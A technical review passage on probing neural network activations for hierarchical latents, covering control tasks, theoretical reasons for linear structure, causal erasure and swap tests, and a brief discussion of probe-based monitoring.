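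Shuffling the labels tests the probe rather than the network. The simplest version is to shuffle the latent's values among all the examples. If a probe still beats guessing on held-out data, that suggests a fault in the procedure. John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed a more demanding version in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*. Among the probes they tested for parts of speech, those with a hidden layer were about as accurate as linear ones but much less selective.

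The latents in the percolation data resemble a control task, since each one assigns a random number to a group of points. A researcher could keep the trained network, redraw the latent values at one level of the tree and fit a new probe. If the score didn't change, the original probe had succeeded by telling the latents apart rather than by finding the values that shaped the training targets. Shuffling points between the groups, while keeping the size of each group fixed, would show how much the probe can memorise when the groups don't follow the tree.

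The equivalent test for the grammar divides the 256 pairs at random among 32 false parents, with eight pairs each. If the activations contained only the true parent, a probe would recover about 12% (31/255) of a false parent's variance. On a random layer at position 2, a probe could read true and false parents equally well. But even a trained layer leaves small differences between synonyms, and a probe with no penalty could use them to memorise the false parents. The test therefore needs a moderate penalty.

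In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued against limiting a probe's capacity. They recommended using the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one underestimates the information in the representation. They saw no real distinction between a probe that learns a task and one that finds the answer already encoded. Later that year, in *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and others proposed reporting accuracy over a range of probe complexities instead of choosing one.

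Their first recommendation follows if the aim is to estimate mutual information, but not if it is to find out what a network makes linearly readable. Even a linear probe can memorise all 256 pairs when the vector is wide enough, so control tasks are useful for linear probes too, particularly at levels with few distinct latents or prefixes.

### Reasons to expect linear structure

Reizinger and colleagues prove that training a network to classify can be enough to make it represent the latents linearly. In their model, each input comes from a latent vector $z$ on a sphere. The latent vectors of each class $c$ follow a bell-shaped distribution around a centre $v_c$, with density proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c\cdot z}$. The proof assumes that different latent vectors produce different inputs, that the classes are numerous and well spread, and that the network reaches the lowest possible loss.

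For equally common classes $a$ and $b$, the true log-odds are

$$\kappa\,(v_a-v_b)\cdot z,$$

which is linear in $z$. The network's output layer calculates them as $\beta\,(w_a-w_b)\cdot f(x)$, which is linear in the activations. At the lowest possible loss the two expressions are equal for every input and every pair of classes. With enough classes, and as many activations as latent dimensions, this forces $f(x)$ to be a linear function of $z$.

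In simulations with five latent dimensions and 100 classes, Reizinger and colleagues recovered the latents with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The $R^2$ fell to 0.82 with 20 dimensions and to 0.66 when they made the classes much tighter. Changing the shape of the distribution to normal made little difference (0.996), but changing it to Laplace lowered the $R^2$ to 0.85.

A strict latent tree violates the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that classes overlap, so any point on the sphere could belong to any of them, but in a taxonomy each point belongs to exactly one branch, and in the Random Hierarchy Model the tokens determine the root. The true log-odds are then infinite, and no network with finite weights reaches the lowest loss. The grammar's hidden symbols also aren't points on a sphere, and the percolation networks predict a number, not a class. A well-trained network with a linear output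 layer still makes the log-odds of its *outputs* linearly readable from its last hidden layer. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's network, these are the log-odds of the next token, which fits the shift from past symbols to predictions in layer 5.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) base their argument in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* on the transformer architecture, which passes information on through linear maps, both when attention copies it between positions and when the last layer turns it into predictions. They prove that any feature decoded through such a map must lie in the same subspace in every context. But they define these features as ones that a linear map can already decode, so the theorem doesn't show that a network has to make a given latent linearly readable.

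Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so even this answer counts as linearly decodable. In some other runs, the number embeddings formed a circle and the linear probe succeeded as well. They conclude that a linear output layer requires linear structure, while a nonlinear one allows it but doesn't require it. A hidden symbol in a grammar is closer to the nonlinear case, because the network never has to output it and later layers can read it nonlinearly. They acknowledge that features which control attention patterns may also fall outside their argument.

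They have better evidence for latents whose classes have names. They took the activations for words such as "France", subtracted the average over all the class words, and used the resulting directions to classify phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With the best attention head in Llama 3 8B, they correctly classified 84% of 300 phrases about six kinds of animals. They used no labelled phrases to build these directions, so memorisation can't explain the result. Picking the best of about a thousand heads could raise the accuracy of guessing from 17% to perhaps 24%, still far below 84%. The method needs a word for each class, so it can't be used for the hidden symbols of an artificial grammar, which have no names.

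## Does the network use what a probe can read?

A latent can pass every control in the previous section without affecting the network's output. People who say that a network "represents" a latent may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a probe can read the latent from the activations, that the network computed it instead of copying it from the input, or that the output depends on it.

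### Copied, computed and used

Suppose the input is three bits, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, set by fair coin flips. The target is the exclusive-or of the first two, and the third is irrelevant. The network keeps a vector of five entries, which starts as $(x_1, x_2, x_3, 0, 0)$. Its only block has a residual connection, so it adds its results to this vector. It writes the exclusive-or into the fourth entry and "both", which is 1 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, into the fifth, leaving the first three unchanged. The output layer copies only the fourth entry.

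| Quantity | Probe $R^2$, input | Probe $R^2$, after the block | Does changing it after the block change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | 1 | 1 | no |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | no |
| Both | 0.67 | 1 | no |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | yes |

A probe reads $x_3$ perfectly in every layer, although the network never uses it. The zero gain over the input reveals this. But the network also computes "both" and the exclusive-or, only one of which affects the output, and the gain doesn't show which. Use also depends on location. The block needs $x_1$ to compute the exclusive-or, but the network doesn't use the copy of $x_1$ that remains afterwards.

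Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson's networks also have residual connections, so large latents that the positions already reveal may be in the same situation as $x_3$.

### Did training put it there?

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) developed a way to test whether a network learned its latents from the process that generated the training data. They trained a language model with 350 million parameters on short programs that move a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. Each training text contained the program and the grid's first and last states, but not the states in between, which were the latents. Probes had to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing a rock.

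Such a probe might itself learn to execute the program. To rule this out, Jin and Rinard fitted a second probe to the same activations, with labels from a false version of the language in which "turn right", "turn left" and "move" had swapped meanings. The false version is just as complicated as the true one, so a probe that executed the program entirely by itself should do equally well on both. They proved that, if the two versions are interchangeable in this way, any better performance on the true one must come from the network's training.

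A one-hidden-layer probe was about 48% accurate for states after 6–10 actions, which had appeared in training as the final states of other programs, and about 52% accurate for shorter and longer sequences. But its advantage over the false version was about 12 percentage points for states after 6–10 actions and only 4 for the others, so accuracy alone ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

The proof also covers the previous section's control with redrawn latent values, because every draw has the same distribution. If probes read the original values better than the redrawn ones, on average over several draws, training caused the difference.

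In Jin and Rinard's method, a researcher varies the process behind the training data, at least hypothetically, and examines how the activations change. This doesn't test whether the network's output depends on the latents. Testing that requires changing the activations and running the rest of the network.

### Erasing a latent

The simplest test is to remove a latent from the activations and measure how much the loss rises. Removing only the probe's weight direction can leave much of the latent behind. Suppose the activations are $h_1=z+n$ and $h_2=n$, where $n$ is noise with the same variance as the latent $z$. The best probe is $h_1-h_2=z$. Removing that direction leaves only the sum $h_1+h_2=z+2n$, from which a new probe still recovers 20% of the latent's variance.

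The direction to remove is the covariance $c=\mathrm{Cov}(h,z)$ between the activations and the latent:

$$h' = h-\frac{c\,c^\top(h-\bar h)}{c^\top c}.$$

After the researcher removes this direction, the covariance is exactly zero, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. In the example, $c$ points along $h_1$, and only noise remains after the removal. A latent with several categories has one such direction for each category, and the researcher removes all of them.

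If removing a latent from the activations doesn't change the loss, the later layers didn't need it or could get it from somewhere else. If the loss rises, the reason may be that the removal also damaged a different latent. Suppose the activations have one entry for each of four equally common species, two of birds and two of fish. Erasing the difference between birds and fish lowers the $R^2$ for each species from 1 to 2/3, so the loss would rise even if the later layers used only the species and not the broader group.

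Erasure can do more damage in a grammar. Suppose a layer contains only the first two tokens of a sentence from Cagnetta and Acevedo's grammar. The tokens' parent symbol has 32 possible values, so erasing it removes 31 directions. The two tokens vary in only 62 directions, so the erasure removes about half of their variance, although a probe could recover only a quarter of the parent's variance. The network would probably predict much worse, and a researcher might conclude that it uses a symbol it hasn't computed yet.

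### Swapping a latent between two inputs

A swap is more informative because it tests for a particular new output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs with different values of the latent, replaces the latent's component in the first activation vector with the corresponding component from the second, and runs the remaining layers on the result. If the network uses the latent, the output should change as though the first input had the second input's value.

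For natural data, nobody knows exactly what that output should be. For synthetic data, the generating program provides it. In the percolation data, raising one latent by $\Delta$ raises the target of each point $x$ under it by

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1+d_x}},$$

where $d_x$ is the point's own level. In the six-point cluster, adding 1 to the root's value should raise the prediction for F by 0.71 and the prediction for A by 0.45. An arbitrary push that happens to increase the output is unlikely to get both amounts right.

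The grammar also provides an exact test. After the first pair of tokens, the probabilities for the third depend only on the pair's parent. Replacing the parent's code at position 2 with the code from another sentence should therefore change the prediction to exactly the probabilities the rules give for the new parent. If the two sentences' first pairs are synonyms, the prediction should stay the same. Both sentences should start with the same token, because later layers can still read the first token at position 1.

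Coarse symbols are harder to swap than fine ones. The symbol above tokens 1–16 is complete at position 16, but the network can recompute it from the finer symbols stored at earlier positions. Changing only position 16 may therefore have little effect even if the network uses the symbol. The swap has to cover every position from which later layers could recover the old value.

### Interventions on hierarchies in language models

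Dawes and colleagues ran an erasure test. While the model generated its answer, they removed the directions found by their distance and depth probes from the activations at one layer, and counted how many of the problems it had previously solved it still got right. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, this reduced accuracy on tree problems about as much as removing the six largest principal components of the activations during reasoning. Removing the six largest components of the node activations reduced accuracy slightly more.

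Those principal components are a much better control than random directions. Six random directions in a vector with about 5,000 entries contain about 0.1% of its variance on average. The probes' directions lie within ten components that usually contain about 90% of the variance for the node tokens, so removing the probes' directions should do more damage than removing random ones, even if they have nothing to do with trees. The probes' directions may also encode a node's position in the answer, which predicts much of the tree distance.

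The reasoning model initially answered 364 school maths problems correctly. It lost 20 of those correct answers (5.5%) after Dawes and colleagues erased the distance directions, 10 (2.7%) after they erased random directions, and 11 after they erased the single depth direction. The effects were larger in a chat model, which lost 34% of its correct answers without the distance directions and 6% without random ones.

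Results were mixed on a benchmark where the network had to identify the common ancestor of two nodes. Of 33 correct answers, 17 remained correct after the probe's directions were erased, and 24 remained correct after a random erasure. But erasing the probe's directions also corrected 16 wrong answers, so overall accuracy stayed the same. Dawes and colleagues describe the evidence outside the artificial trees as exploratory and acknowledge that correlated structure could explain some of the effects.

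Sakata and colleagues ran a test closer to a swap. To move Paris from France to Germany, they subtracted France's direction from the activations for "Paris" in every layer and added Germany's. They counted the edit as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, their directions identified the right parent for 93% of organisations but changed the model's answer for only 57%. For a linear classifier's directions, the figures were 72% and 35%. The gap between identifying parents and changing answers was largest in Qwen3 14B, where the figures for organisms were 80% and 12%.

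These successes show that the directions can influence the answer, but the model may not normally rely on them. A large enough push along a direction may have effects that natural variation along it doesn't. A stricter test would check whether the model's other answers change consistently with the taxonomy. For example, one successful intervention changed the model's answer for the country of the city of Silvassa from India to Japan. If the model uses the hierarchy, the same intervention should change its answer for the region from Southern to Eastern Asia and leave its answer for the continent unchanged.

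### Readable relations and wrong answers

Liang and colleagues compared what probes read from eight language models with what the same models answered. Their baselines already complicate the claim that the models computed the properties in question. These are the macro-F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B and for readers that receive only the sketch's numerical parameters:

| | Relation between two parts | Status of whole sketch |
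|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, raw input | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Boosted decision trees, raw input | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, untrained network | 0.531 | 0.681 |
| Linear probe, pretrained network | 0.717 | 0.728 |

The boosted trees, a nonlinear method, do nearly as well on the raw input, so the information is already there and the network makes it linearly accessible. But the untrained network accounts for 86% of the gain over the input for the coarse property and 46% for the fine one, so training accounts for a much larger share of the gain for the fine property.

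Liang and colleagues then asked each model to name the relation by completing a line of text, using the same pairs as for the probe. The probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725. The models' answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344, where uniform guessing would give 0.125. Mistral-7B, the lowest scorer, answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's preference for certain labels raised the scores to 0.142–0.380, but every model still scored at least 0.345 below its probe.

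So the models mostly fail to express relations that a probe can read, at least in this format. They might still use those relations for something else, such as predicting the next coordinate in a sketch. Liang and colleagues didn't ask the models for the coarse property, the status of the whole sketch, in this test, so the gap for that property is unknown.

Their interventions don't settle whether the model uses what the probe reads either. In one, they added noise to the input for one part of the sketch and then restored that part's original activations at a later layer. Restoring them at the layer the probe reads recovered the probe's original prediction in 44–58% of the cases where the noise had changed it. This measures the effect on the probe, not on the model's answer. In the other, they pushed the activations from the average for "no constraint" towards the average for "parallel".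 At the strongest setting, at most 7% of answers changed to "parallel", no more than after some random pushes.

Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs raised their answers' scores to 0.637–0.699. The models might have learned to report relations they already represented, but fine-tuning can also change the representations. Liang and colleagues don't claim to have distinguished between these explanations.

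### A test for the percolation network

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson ran no causal test. To find out whether their networks use the latents at a given level, a researcher could:

- pick two points under different latents at that level, with values $z_i$ and $z_j$;
- after one of the blocks, shift the first point's activations along the covariance direction for that level until its component matches the second point's;
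- run the remaining layers and record the change in the output;
- repeat this for many pairs, and regress the changes on $(z_j-z_i)/\sqrt{1+d_x}$.

A slope of 1 would mean that the output responds to the latent exactly as the target does, and a slope of 0 would mean that it does not respond to the component at all. As a control, directions fitted to redrawn latent values should give a slope near 0. Comparing slopes for latents of different sizes would then show whether the network uses coarse latents as much as a probe does.

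The swap should have a small but measurable effect, changing the output by about 0.15 for a typical point in a cluster of 5,000. The network's errors on the target don't obscure this change, because the test compares the network's outputs before and after the swap. The upper levels of the one-cluster data would be of little use, since nearly all the points there share one latent, leaving almost nothing to swap.

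A low slope would still be ambiguous, because the training targets don't determine the individual latent values, and the network might use the same branches with different values. A fairer version of the test would replace $z_i$ and $z_j$ with the average target of the points under each latent, which the training data does determine. The expected change in output would then be the difference between the two averages, provided the finer differences within each branch stay fixed.

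### Is reading enough for monitoring?

A probe that reliably identifies the topic of a text or the state of a sketch can be useful for monitoring a network even if the network ignores that information. Using activations can also reduce the amount of labelled data a monitor needs. With 400 labelled pairs, Liang and colleagues' probes scored 0.611–0.627, while boosted trees on the raw numbers reached at most 0.484. The trees matched the probes only with far more data.

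This argument supports using a probe to monitor the input, but not to predict what the network will do. A probe on Mistral-7B would correctly detect many parallel lines in sketches for which the model outputs "Coincident". Predicting the model's answer from the probe's output would usually give the wrong answer.

A monitor that relies on an unused latent may also fail after further training. In the three-bit network, training could shrink or overwrite the copy of $x_3$ without increasing the loss, which would break the old probe. Training is more likely to preserve a latent in some form if the output depends on it, though not necessarily in the direction that the probe reads. If a coarse latent is already linearly readable from the input, a monitor can read it there instead of from the activations.
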